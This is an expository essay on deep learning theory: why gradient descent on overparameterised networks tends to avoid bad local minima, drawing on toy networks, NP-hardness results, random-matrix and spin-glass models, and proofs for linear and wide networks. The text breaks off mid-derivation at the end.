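# Why deep neural networks may settle into structures that minimise loss: data, loss function and hardware

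## What is to be explained, and how does the argument run?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. In the most common design, neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A deep network has many layers. The architecture is the fixed plan that specifies the number of layers, their sizes, and the operations that connect them. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and a large language model has many billions of them.

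Training finds the network's parameters from examples. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) concentrates on supervised learning, where each example pairs an input with the output the network should give. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are, for instance by their squared difference from the desired ones, and training lowers the average loss over the examples. With the architecture and the data fixed, the loss depends only on the parameters, so it defines a landscape in which each setting of the parameters is a location and the loss is the height there.

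Gradient descent moves downhill on this landscape. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each step changes every parameter a little, in proportion to its slope and in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Real training almost always uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which estimates the slopes from a small sample of the examples at each step because using the full dataset would take too much computation. Both methods use only the slopes at the current point, so they could in principle get stuck in a hollow far above the lowest point of the landscape, and researchers long expected this to happen with neural networks.

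One ambitious explanation of how deep neural networks reach low loss is that the data, the loss function and the hardware leave very little room for variation, so training settles into something near the best available structure and rarely gets stuck on the way. This explanation combines several claims of quite different quality, and the example of a very small network helps to distinguish them.

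### A network with two weights

The network takes a number x, multiplies it by a, multiplies the result by b, and outputs abx. Suppose there is a single training example, with input 1 and desired output 1. Half the squared error is then

L = ½(1 − ab)²

A network whose layers only multiply, like this one, is called a deep linear network. It computes a linear function, but its loss is not convex in the weights. With a convex loss, the loss halfway between two points never exceeds the average of the loss at the two. Here, the settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both give zero loss, but the point halfway between them, a = b = 0, gives a loss of ½. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list deep linear networks among the few cases that theorists can solve completely, and compare their role to that of the harmonic oscillator in physics.

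The slopes are

∂L/∂a = −b(1 − ab) and ∂L/∂b = −a(1 − ab)

Training starts at a = 0.5 and b = 1, where the loss is 0.125. The slopes of the loss with respect to a and b are −0.5 and −0.25, so a step with learning rate 0.1 adds 0.05 to a and 0.025 to b. The product ab rises from 0.5 to about 0.564, and the loss falls to about 0.095. Further steps move the product towards 1.

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which every slope is zero, so gradient descent does not move. This loss has critical points wherever ab = 1 and where a and b are both zero. The type of critical point depends on the curvature, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, positive where the loss curves upwards and negative where it curves downwards. In the two-weight network, the Hessian's diagonal entries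 are b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1.

At the origin, the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are −1, so the eigenvalues are +1 and −1. The loss rises along the line a = −b, because the product becomes negative and moves away from 1, and falls along the line a = b. The origin is therefore a saddle point, a critical point where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A run that starts exactly on the line a = −b converges to the saddle point. From any other start, sufficiently small steps lead to zero loss.

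The loss has its minimum value, zero, everywhere on the curve ab = 1. There the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are 1, its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, and its trace is a² + b². One curvature is therefore 0, in the direction along the curve, and the other is a² + b². The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, here a² + b², is called the sharpness. It is 2 at a = b = 1 and just over 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1, even though the network computes the same function at both points, with its output equal to its input.

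The minima form a curve instead of a single point because the network is overparameterised, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. One training example imposes one equation, ab = 1, on two unknowns, which leaves one degree of freedom. A network with a million parameters and a single output that fits a thousand examples exactly would typically have 999,000.

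This landscape has no bad local minimum, which is a setting that no small change improves although a lower loss exists elsewhere. Such a landscape is usually called benign. Adding an activation function between the two weights can be enough to change this. One example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The loss becomes ½(1 − b·max(0, a))². Whenever a is negative, the output is 0, the loss is ½, and no small adjustment of either weight changes it, so every point in that half of the plane is a bad local minimum.

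Extra depth causes a milder problem. With three weights in a row and no activation function, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and all its second derivatives are zero at the origin. Increasing all three weights together from there still lowers the loss, but the Hessian does not show this. The origin is a degenerate saddle, and gradient descent moves very slowly near such points.

### Why training ought to be hard

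The two-weight network is easy because we can see all of it. But for networks in general, some theorems appear to rule out reliable training.

They use the notion of NP-hardness. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for a huge family of puzzles, among them the satisfiability problem: given a long logical formula, decide whether any assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true. Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) traces the result that finding loss-minimising weights is NP-hard back to work from 1988 and 1989. These early networks had on-off neurons, and they were tiny: *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) recalls that three neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second already suffice for hardness,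 and then proves a similar result for fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers. (A hidden layer is one that lies between the input and the output.)

*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) shows that even for a single ReLU, finding the weights with the smallest squared error is NP-hard, and so is getting even roughly close to that error. For a sum of two ReLUs, the problem is NP-hard even when some setting of the weights fits every example perfectly (the realisable case).

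If one ReLU can fit all the examples, linear programming can find the fit quickly. An example with a positive desired output fixes the value of the weighted sum, and an example with a desired output of zero only requires the sum to be zero or less. If no perfect fit exists, one also has to choose which examples to leave on the flat side of the ReLU. With two ReLUs, one has to work out which unit is active on which example. In both cases, a problem that looked smooth is partly combinatorial, and the number of arrangements to consider can grow exponentially with the number of examples.

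*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that training remains NP-hard in general even when the number of input dimensions is fixed, so low-dimensional data does not remove the difficulty. Other versions of the problem are probably harder still. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) places training in a class whose typical problem is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most theorists think this class is larger than NP. These results concern only fitting the training examples, not performance on new data.

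Yet neural networks usually do fit their examples. Simon and colleagues state that they optimise and generalise better than classical theories can guarantee or explain. Petersen and Zech recall that when deep learning began to succeed, mathematicians broadly agreed that they did not understand why it worked, and could name many reasons why it seemingly should not.

There is no contradiction, because an NP-hardness theorem excludes only a fast method that succeeds on every instance. The hard instances in the proofs are datasets that encode logical puzzles, and nobody deliberately trains a network on those. The theorems also assume a fixed network size. With more neurons, a perfect fit can become easy to write down. For example, if each input is a single number and the n examples have different inputs, a layer of n ReLUs plus an output bias can trace a jagged line through every example.

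The theorems rule out any account of why training works that would apply equally to every dataset and to networks of every size, unless complexity theory is badly mistaken. A good account has to draw on something particular, such as the surplus of parameters or some regularity in real data. Size alone is not enough for every target, since gradient descent struggles to learn some very simple rules, such as parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), even in large networks.

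### The argument, assembled

The argument that deep neural networks may settle into a near-optimal structure combines ideas from neuroscience, learning theory and informal discussion among AI researchers, and no single text seems to set it out in full. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The data and the loss function together determine which behaviour scores well.
2. The gradient acts on every parameter that affects the loss, so training keeps changing whatever could still lower it.
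3. The machine limits which computations are affordable.
4. Few bad local minima stand in the way.
5. So training ends in a structure near the best available.

Explaining a learning system by what it optimises has a clear source in neuroscience. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) proposed that the brain optimises cost functions (another name for loss functions), which differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops. It also proposed that the brain optimises them within an architecture already suited to the problems the animal faces. A later formulation in systems neuroscience condenses the idea into three components that a network's designer specifies: the objective function, the learning rule and the architecture.

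This supports the argument less than one might expect. Marblestone and colleagues see no reason to assume that a generic learning algorithm, however powerful, would learn precisely what humans need to know in the order they need it. On their account, evolution supplied the right sequence of cost functions and considerable prior structure. Much of the efficiency would then be in the plan before any learning starts. The five steps specify only that the learning rule uses gradients, whereas the later formulation treats the rule as a separate component.

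The claim about the gradient is the one most clearly true of real training, though it is easy to overstate. Marblestone and colleagues contrast gradient methods with a cruder procedure, the "twiddle" algorithm, which nudges one weight, checks whether the loss went down, keeps or reverses the nudge, and moves on to the next weight. With a billion weights, one round of adjustments takes a billion trials. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, finds all the slopes together with roughly as much computation as a few runs of the network. So training tends to correct every parameter that matters at every step. But a slope measures only the effect of a small change in one parameter while the others stay fixed. At the origin of the two-weight landscape, both slopes are zero although both weights matter. In the ReLU version, if a is negative, it gets no correction however long training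 lasts.

The universal learning hypothesis about the brain is the boldest precedent for the claim that a network's structure comes mostly from its data. According to this hypothesis, evolution provides the learning machinery, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and experience produces nearly everything else. The rival view, evolved modularity, is that the brain consists largely of innate circuits for particular tasks. The best-known evidence for universal learning comes from Sharma and colleagues, who in 2000 rerouted the visual pathway of ferrets into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That tissue developed the edge-detecting responses typical of visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see. Some blind people who navigate by echo also use what would ordinarily be visual cortex to do so.

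Critics point out that the same specialised regions appear in the same places in different people and even in different species, and that repurposed tissue rarely works as well as the original. Defenders answer that location may simply follow wiring, since the visual area is where the visual signal arrives, and that the ferrets' deficit may come from crude surgery. Even if the defenders are right, the ferrets are evidence that input shapes structure, but not that the resulting structure is near the best available. Its measured performance was somewhat worse than that of the ordinary structure.

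The argument's conclusion descends most directly from the program-synthesis hypothesis, which circulates widely among researchers at AI laboratories and those who study the internal workings of networks. According to this hypothesis, deep learning amounts to a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. A "program" here is any solution that combines small pieces, each of which operates on only a few inputs, as opposed to a giant lookup table. The underlying ideal is Solomonoff induction, a theory from the 1960s in which a learner considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can carry that out, but the hypothesis is that gradient descent finds similar solutions with much less computation.

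Some cases fit it well. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113 (as on a clock face with 113 hours). At first the network only memorised its training examples, but after much longer training it answered unseen sums correctly. Nanda and colleagues found that it represents each number as a position on a circle and adds numbers by combining angles with trigonometric identities, a method that the training examples did not describe.

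The same case also exposes a gap in the argument. The memorised table already fitted the training examples almost perfectly, so a better fit cannot explain why training favoured the algorithm. Researchers have a fairly good idea of the cause, which is weight decay, an extra penalty on large weights that the experimenters had chosen to include. The data and the ordinary loss did not determine the outcome on their own. It is also unsettled whether clean algorithms like this one are typical of large networks or arise only in small, heavily constrained ones, because the tools for analysing networks rarely give such complete answers.

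Proponents of the program-synthesis hypothesis have narrowed down where to look for an explanation of why training succeeds. In the two-weight network, the loss is ½(1 − c)², where c = ab. As a function of c, this is a bowl with a single lowest point, so the saddle comes entirely from how the two weights combine into one output. The usual losses are likewise convex as functions of a network's outputs, and people use much the same losses with far less successful models. So deep networks are probably trainable because of the map from parameters to functions, which depends on the architecture. This doesn't explain how the map makes training succeed, but it suggests that architecture deserves a more prominent place than it has in the five steps, where it can enter only through the machine's limits.

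### What would follow if the steps held

"A structure near the best available" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The most modest reading is that training reaches low loss on the training examples. The two-weight network does so from every starting point outside a single line. Simon and colleagues suggest that a network converges to a local minimum of a loss landscape shaped by its architecture and training data, just as a physical system settles into equilibrium at a local minimum of its potential. The analogy describes settling well, but a local minimum can still have high loss, so the modest reading also needs the claim that bad minima are rare.

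A stronger reading is that separate runs end in the same structure. Whether this is true of the two-weight network depends on what counts as structure, because every successful run ends with the same function but the weights may lie anywhere on the curve ab = 1. In larger networks, there is an intermediate possibility that the weights differ but the steps of the computation match. People who say that networks "converge" do not always specify whether they mean the function, the steps or the weights.

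The strongest reading is that the structure is efficient and fits the hardware, meaning that it wastes little time, energy or memory on the machine that runs it. The two-weight network does not meet this standard because it performs two multiplications, while a single weight of 1 would compute the same function with one. Training will never remove the redundant multiplication, because the loss is already zero and ordinary gradient descent does not change the architecture, which sets the number of weights.

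For larger networks, finding the smallest possible number of hidden neurons is also intractable in the worst case. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that this problem is NP-hard for any fixed number of inputs and outputs. The proof builds a target function from a satisfiability problem, so ordinary targets may be much easier, just as ordinary training problems may be. But while standard training usually succeeds in lowering the loss, it includes no procedure for reducing the number of neurons.

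The ordinary loss contains no term for time or energy. Two networks with identical outputs have identical loss even if one takes a hundred times as long to run, and the gradient is the same whatever the price of electricity. Some engineers add a term for time or energy, but then the pressure to save either comes from that term. Without it, the claim that networks favour computations needing little time or energy has to rest mainly on people choosing architectures that run fast on the chips they have (the "hardware lottery"). This choice does influence what networks look like, but it happens before training begins and between one generation of networks and the next, so it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find computations that suit the hardware within a single run.

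The conclusion is often stated using the phrase "efficient optimiser", which has two meanings. It can describe a network that achieves low loss for its size. It can also mean a learned optimiser, which is a trained network that itself runs a search or an optimisation procedure when someone uses it, for example by generating candidate plans, scoring them and keeping the best. Showing that a network achieves low loss for its size does not show that it is a learned optimiser. The two-weight network reaches zero loss without any search, and a network that does contain a search might be wasteful.

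The five steps also leave out two things that every real training run has. Simon and colleagues characterise a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, and they include the parameters' starting values and settings such as the learning rate in the learning rule. Starting values matter even with two weights. When the steps are very small, a² − b² stays constant because a² and b² change at the same rate. A run therefore stays on the hyperbola where it began, and its starting point determines which of the infinitely many minima it reaches. From a = 0.5 and b = 1, it ends near a = 0.83 and b = 1.20, with a sharpness of about 2.1. From a = 0.1 and b = 3, it ends near a = 0.33 and b = 3.02, with a sharpness of about 9.2.

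The learning rate can also change where a run settles, even with the same data, loss and machine. Close to a minimum, each step multiplies a small error in the steepest direction by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the sharpness. At a learning rate of 0.25 and a sharpness of 9.2, this factor is −1.3, so the error changes sign and grows with every step. A run that would have settled at that minimum with tiny steps must instead move to a flatter part of the curve or fail to settle at all.

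## Why might bad local minima be rare in networks with many parameters?

The usual argument that bad local minima rarely hinder training is based on the number of parameters. At a local minimum, the loss does not fall in any direction, and a network with a billion parameters has a billion independent directions. If the loss falls along even one of them, gradient descent can escape. So the more parameters a network has, the less likely it seems that any given critical point is a minimum. Physicists developed versions of this argument for random surfaces before anyone tested it on neural networks, and their results differ in important ways from what simply counting directions suggests.

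### Counting directions

A critical point is a local minimum if every eigenvalue of its Hessian is positive. If each of n eigenvalues is independently positive or negative with equal probability, the chance that all are positive is 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 for n = 10 and about 10⁻³⁰¹ for n = 1,000.

But the eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent, even when its entries are random. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, treated the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix as electric charges on a line, which repel one another while an outside force pulls them towards zero. Left alone, the charges spread out evenly around zero, with a density shaped like a semicircle, so about half the eigenvalues are negative. For all of them to be positive, the charges have to squeeze onto one side. Every charge repels every other, so the cost of squeezing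 them grows with the number of pairs, roughly as n². For real symmetric matrices, the kind to which Hessians belong, Dean and Majumdar found that the probability falls as

exp(−(ln 3)/4 · n²) ≈ exp(−0.2747n²)

At n = 10, the formula gives a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 850 billion, compared with 1 in 1,024 for independent directions. This figure is a rough indication at best, because the formula gives only the leading behaviour for large n and omits terms proportional to n, which Dean and Majumdar describe as significant. An extra term of only −0.4n in the exponent would make the probability at n = 10 another 55 times smaller. At n = 2, the formula gives 1/3, while an exact calculation gives 0.146. The constant itself is well supported, since simulations with n up to about 30 gave 0.2755.

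### Critical points of random surfaces

Neither estimate accounts for a critical point's height on the surface. In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) calculated the average number of critical points at each height and index for Gaussian random fields, which are random surfaces whose heights at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The index is the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues that are negative, so a minimum has index 0 and a maximum has index 1.

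The eigenvalues at these critical points again form a semicircle, but its position depends on the height of the critical point. At average height the semicircle is centred on zero, so half the directions lead down. At lower critical points it is further to the right, so fewer directions lead down. Below a certain threshold the whole semicircle is above zero, so nearly all critical points are minima. Just above the threshold, the index (the fraction of directions that lead down) rises slowly with height. A tenth of the way from the threshold to the average height, Bray and Dean's formula gives an index of about 0.02. With a million parameters, that would still be some 19,000 downward directions.

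The sliding also makes minima less rare. In an ordinary random matrix, the probability that all the eigenvalues lie on one side of zero shrinks exponentially with n². Bray and Dean point out that this n² dependence disappears for the Hessians of a Gaussian field at its critical points. Their formulas imply that minima make up roughly e⁻ⁿ of all critical points when n is large. Putting in n = 10 gives about 1 in 22,000. So the random-matrix estimate is wrong for random surfaces, even before considering networks.

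Even if minima are a small share of critical points, there can still be many of them, because the number of critical points may also grow exponentially with n. Bray and Dean found that a box with sides below a characteristic length almost surely contains no minima, while in a larger box the expected number of minima grows exponentially. In *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, Azaïs and Delmas (2025) distinguish three regimes by how fast the region's volume grows with its dimension. Critical points form layers according to their index in only one of these regimes.

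The share of critical points that are minima also doesn't predict where training ends. Gradient descent moves away from saddle points and settles in minima, so it can end in a minimum however rare minima are. For example, a loss could be the sum of 100 separate curves, one for each parameter, each with a dip to 0, a dip to 1 and a hump between them. Only (2/3)¹⁰⁰ of the critical points, about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, are minima, but practically every run ends in one. If the two dips are equally wide, the final loss will typically be near 50, although the lowest possible loss is 0.

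Bray and Dean's result gives some reason to expect minima to be low, because most minima of a Gaussian field lie close to a single level, well below the average height. But a larger region has a deeper lowest point, while the level of most minima stays the same. It is therefore safer to conclude that most minima have similar loss than that most are nearly as good as the best one.

### Do networks behave like random surfaces?

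Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) were the first to try to test this, in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. They needed to find critical points of every kind, including saddle points, which gradient descent tends to leave. They therefore searched with Newton's method, which uses the curvature to estimate where the gradient will reach zero and jumps there, so it converges to saddle points as well as minima.

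The networks were small enough for exact calculations. The images came from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and were shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. On MNIST, Dauphin and colleagues ran 200 searches, half starting near points that 20 training runs had passed through and half starting at random weights. On CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 passes through the data, then searched from each network's final weights.

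The higher the loss at the points they found, the larger the share of directions that curved downwards, as on a Gaussian surface. The eigenvalues also shifted to the left as the loss rose, but they did not form a semicircle. Many were zero, so the surface was nearly flat in many directions. Dauphin and colleagues concluded that saddle points and the plateaus around them, rather than bad minima, are the main obstacle to training.

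Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to explain why a network should resemble a random surface at all. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from the inputs to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along the way, provided that every ReLU on the path is active. With H layers of weights, every term is a product of H weights. The energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins, has the same form, with spins in place of weights and random numbers in place of data. To turn this resemblance into an equivalence, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that:

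- every path has its own independent Gaussian input, although in a real network one input feeds many paths;
- every path is active with the same probability, regardless of the input;
- a much smaller set of distinct weights could replace the full set with little loss of accuracy (redundancy), and these weights are spread almost evenly over the connections (uniformity);
- the sum of the squared weights is fixed, so that the weights lie on a sphere.

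Existing theorems about spin glasses then apply. In a very large model, critical points with only a few downward directions lie in a band just above the global minimum. The lowest layer of the band contains only minima, the next also contains saddle points with one downward direction, and so on. Above the band, almost every critical point has a great many downward directions.

The width of the band depends on depth. If the average height is 0, the formulas for three layers of weights give about −1.657 per dimension for the global minimum and −1.633 for the top of the band, a difference of 1.5%. For ten layers, the values are about −2.14 and −1.90, a difference of 11%. So even if all the assumptions hold, the argument is less reassuring for deeper networks, because a local minimum in the band can be further above the global minimum.

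Choromanska and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on 10 × 10 versions of the MNIST digits. The final losses varied widely among the small networks and less as the networks grew. In the networks whose Hessians they checked, which had up to 100 hidden units, only around 1% of the eigenvalues were negative at the end of training. These results seem to be better evidence than the match with spin glasses, because they come from networks trained with ordinary SGD. But the variation was in the loss on new examples, not the training loss, and the networks had only one hidden layer. Runs can also end at similar losses without being near the lowest possible loss.

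Choromanska and colleagues themselves called these assumptions "possibly unrealistic". *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), which applies the same method to another architecture, states that they do not hold. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer derives explicit links to networks and instead uses surfaces like those of spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) still describes the assumptions of independence and redundancy as unverified for practical architectures.

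Another problem is that the model leaves out the data. Noise replaces the inputs, and the labels cancel for one of the two losses that Choromanska and colleagues treat. The NP-hardness theorems imply that some datasets make training hard, so a theory without the dataset can describe at most what is typical.

### Where the random-matrix picture fails

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with about 500 billion distinct entries. The weights and the dataset determine all of them, just as a and b determine the whole matrix in the two-weight network, so the entries don't resemble independent draws. In his dissertation, *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, Frye (2020) notes that the semicircle has no concentration of eigenvalues at exactly zero, whereas the Hessians of typical networks have many zero eigenvalues and a few very large ones.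 He describes a refined model that adds a second type of random matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues and can have many zero eigenvalues. This model fits better and still predicts few bad minima.

The zero eigenvalues matter because, in the counting argument, every direction leads either up or down. At the bad local minima of the two-weight ReLU network, every eigenvalue is zero. Adding weights does not necessarily prevent such minima. Frye gives the example of a layer whose biases are so negative that all its ReLUs output zero. The loss is then constant nearby and can be arbitrarily high.

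### Searches that stopped in the wrong place

Frye wanted to extend Dauphin and colleagues' searches for critical points to larger networks, but his searches did not converge. To check for mistakes, he tried them on a deep linear network whose critical points mathematicians had known exactly since the 1980s. The searches worked there if he kept only points with a very small gradient, but a looser cutoff gave a badly wrong relation between loss and index. They failed again on a nonlinear network. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) traced much of the failure to what they call gradient-flat points.

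A search for critical points aims for zero slope, which need not occur at a minimum of the loss. In one dimension, Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature. If the slope is 6 and increases by 2 per unit of distance, it should reach zero 3 units back. With many parameters, the gradient g replaces the slope and the Hessian H replaces the curvature, and the method solves g + Hp = 0 for the step p. An alternative is to use gradient descent on half the squared length of the gradient, which means moving in the direction −Hg.

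Both methods are meant to stop where g = 0, but they can also stop where Hg = 0 and g is not zero. At such a point the loss still slopes, but a small step along the gradient leaves the gradient almost unchanged, so the search has no local information about how to make the gradient smaller.

Frye and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two variables. Along the line y = 0 it is

f(x) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 40

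and its slope is x³ − 6x + 9. At x = 2 the slope is 5. Going left, it falls to about 3.34 at x = √2, rises again, and finally reaches zero at x = −3, the only critical point. Gradient descent from x = 2 rolls all the way down to −3, because the function keeps falling. A search for zero slope can get stuck at √2, because the slope is steeper on both sides. The search for critical points thus has bad local minima of its own.

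To see how often this happens, Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches on a small network that learned to reproduce 4 × 4-pixel versions of the MNIST digits. Only 14% ended at likely critical points, 28% ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest ended at neither. The researchers then plotted loss against index for the flattest point from each search. Most of these points were not critical points, yet the plot showed the same kind of rising curve that Dauphin and colleagues had found. The likely critical points did not follow the curve. They had the same loss as a network with all its parameters set to zero, and moving in a few directions would still have lowered it.

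We can only infer that the 2014 searches had the same fault, because Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small the gradient was at the points they plotted, and Frye and colleagues lacked the details to repeat the experiment exactly. But one of the 2014 paper's training curves appears to end with a gradient of length about 1, only ten times smaller than during training, so the inference seems well founded. Frye concludes that the famous results "need an asterisk". This removes evidence that bad minima are rare, but it does not show that they are common. Frye and colleagues did find one in an overparameterised network with random labels, and there are now proofs that they exist in a wide range of networks.

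### "There is always a way down"

People often make a stronger version of this argument online. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so at a local minimum the loss would have to rise in each of 175 billion directions. They argue that any randomness in the landscape makes this extremely unlikely, and that training can always reduce the loss further. Some add that large models have no optima at all, unless the loss has a minimum value it can reach or a penalty keeps the weights from growing.

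The last point is partly right. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, penalises a network for giving the correct answer a low probability. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights can often keep lowering this loss, so no finite setting of the weights is best. But this doesn't depend on high dimension, since it can also happen in a classifier with a single weight. With squared error, extra parameters tend to create more minima, as they did in the two-weight network.

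Having many directions to move in is not enough by itself to make bad local minima rare. The energy of a piece of glass depends on the positions of an enormous number of particles, yet they still get stuck. Bray and Dean attribute jamming in many such systems to their large number of local minima. One can also write a satisfiability puzzle as a smooth loss with one parameter per variable, and if many directions were enough, puzzles with a million variables would be easy.

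Extra directions help only if they affect the loss. Suppose the two-weight ReLU network has 100 hidden units instead of one, and its output is the sum of their contributions. It now has 200 weights, but any setting in which all 100 input weights are negative is still a bad local minimum, because no small change to the weights lowers the loss. If each input weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, the probability of starting at such a setting is only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. With even one active unit, some small change to the weights usually lowers the loss. The extra units therefore help a great deal by making a bad start unlikely, although all the bad minima still exist.

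## What has been proved about local minima?

Mathematicians have proved that networks without activation functions have no bad local minima. For networks with activation functions, they have guarantees that hold at very large widths, but also proofs that bad minima exist at any width.

### Deep linear networks

In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) studied linear networks with one hidden layer, trained to minimise squared error. These networks have n inputs, n outputs and p hidden units, where p is at most n, so at most p independent combinations of the inputs can pass through the hidden layer.

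The simplest case is a network that has to reproduce its input. How well it can do this depends on the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, which are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs. Each eigenvalue measures how much the examples vary along its direction. Suppose the network has three inputs and one hidden unit, and the eigenvalues are 5, 3 and 1. At a critical point, the network either keeps exactly one of the three directions or outputs zero. Its error is the sum of the eigenvalues of the directions it discards, so the error is 4 if it keeps the first direction, 6 if it keeps the second, 8 if it keeps the third and 9 if it keeps none.

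Only the error of 4 is a minimum. The critical point at 6 is a saddle because rotating the direction that the network keeps from the second towards the first lowers the error. After a rotation by an angle θ, the network captures 3cos²θ + 5sin²θ of the variation, so the error is 6 − 2sin²θ, which falls steadily to 4 as θ increases to 90°. A similar rotation lowers the error whenever a network keeps one direction and discards another with a larger eigenvalue.

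The general theorem also covers desired outputs that differ from the inputs. The relevant matrix is then the covariance of the best linear predictions of those outputs, and Baldi and Hornik assume that its eigenvalues are all positive and distinct. With n = 20 and p = 10, there are 184,756 ways to choose which directions to keep, and all but one give saddles. Baldi pointed out separately that saddles with lower error are harder to escape because fewer directions reduce the error. In the example, a network at the saddle with error 8 can rotate towards either of two better directions, but at the saddle with error 6 there is only one.

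The lowest error in this example is still 4, because one hidden unit can't represent three independent directions. Having no bad local minima guarantees only the best result the architecture allows.

Baldi and Hornik stated that the main features of this landscape also hold with several hidden layers, but did not prove it. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, gave a proof for squared error and for layers of any number and width. If X holds the inputs and Y the desired outputs, with one column per example, the theorem assumes that:

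- XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank;
- there are no more outputs than inputs;
- the covariance matrix of the best linear predictions has distinct eigenvalues.

Every local minimum is then a global minimum, and every other critical point is a saddle.

Depth makes some saddles flatter. Kawaguchi proved that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle when there is one hidden layer, but has none at some saddles when there are two or more. In the network with three weights and loss ½(1 − abc)², the saddles are the points on the three coordinate axes, where at least two weights are zero. On the axis where a and b are zero, the negative eigenvalue is −|c|, so the downward curvature weakens towards the origin and vanishes there.

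Only that one point is degenerate, but training near it can be slow. If all weights start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, the two-weight network takes about 40 steps to bring its weights up to 0.5, and the three-weight network takes about 1,000. Starting from 0.001 instead adds about 24 steps for the two-weight network but makes the three-weight network take ten times as long.

Kawaguchi also extended the theorem to ReLU networks. He kept only the spin-glass model's assumptions that make paths active at random, independently of the inputs and weights. The loss then measures the difference between the desired output and the network's output averaged over all patterns of active paths. That average is a linear function of the inputs, so the theorem for linear networks applies. But averaging removes the nonlinearity that distinguishes a ReLU network from a linear one, so I don't count this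 as a result about real ReLU networks.

### Away from the critical points

Classifying critical points leaves out most of the landscape. In *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) describe more of it, assuming only that no input variable is an exact linear combination of the others across the examples.

Lejay and colleagues multiply all the layers together into one matrix Z. As in the two-weight network, the squared error is a simple bowl as a function of the product, but here the bottleneck also limits the rank of Z. They then define the "critical thalweg", named after the geographers' word for the line along the bottom of a valley. It consists of the matrices Z whose error cannot be lowered by inserting another linear layer in front of them, and all critical points lie on it.

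They prove that every saddle has a path to the global minimum along which the loss never rises. The directions that the network keeps first rotate towards those with larger eigenvalues, as in the example above. If the bottleneck has room for more directions, the network then adds them.

This does not prove that gradient descent follows such a path. Lejay and colleagues tested gradient descent on networks with 300 inputs, 200 hidden units and 250 outputs, averaging 50 runs of 2,000 steps. The runs came close to the thalweg, after which the loss kept falling, but more slowly. No run settled at a saddle. The researchers have not yet proved that the thalweg attracts gradient descent or how quickly runs approach it.

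### A short proof for wide networks

With activation functions, there is a surprisingly short argument that a wide enough network has no bad local minima. It is almost correct.

Take a network with one output and N training examples. Let F be the matrix of outputs from the last hidden layer, with one row per example and one column per neuron. If w is the vector of output weights and y the vector of desired outputs, the loss is ½‖Fw − y‖². At a critical point, the slope with respect to every output weight is zero, so

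Fᵀ(Fw − y) = 0

If F has rank N, its rows are linearly independent, so Fᵀ sends only the zero vector to zero. Therefore Fw = y, and the loss is zero. The earlier layers only need to produce a matrix F of rank N, which requires at least N neurons in the last hidden layer.

For example, let the inputs be 1, 2 and 3, with desired outputs 1, 0 and 2. Three ReLU neurons compute max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2). Then

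F = [1 0 0; 2 1 0; 3 2 1]

where semicolons separate the rows. Write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the errors on the three examples. The three slopes are zero when

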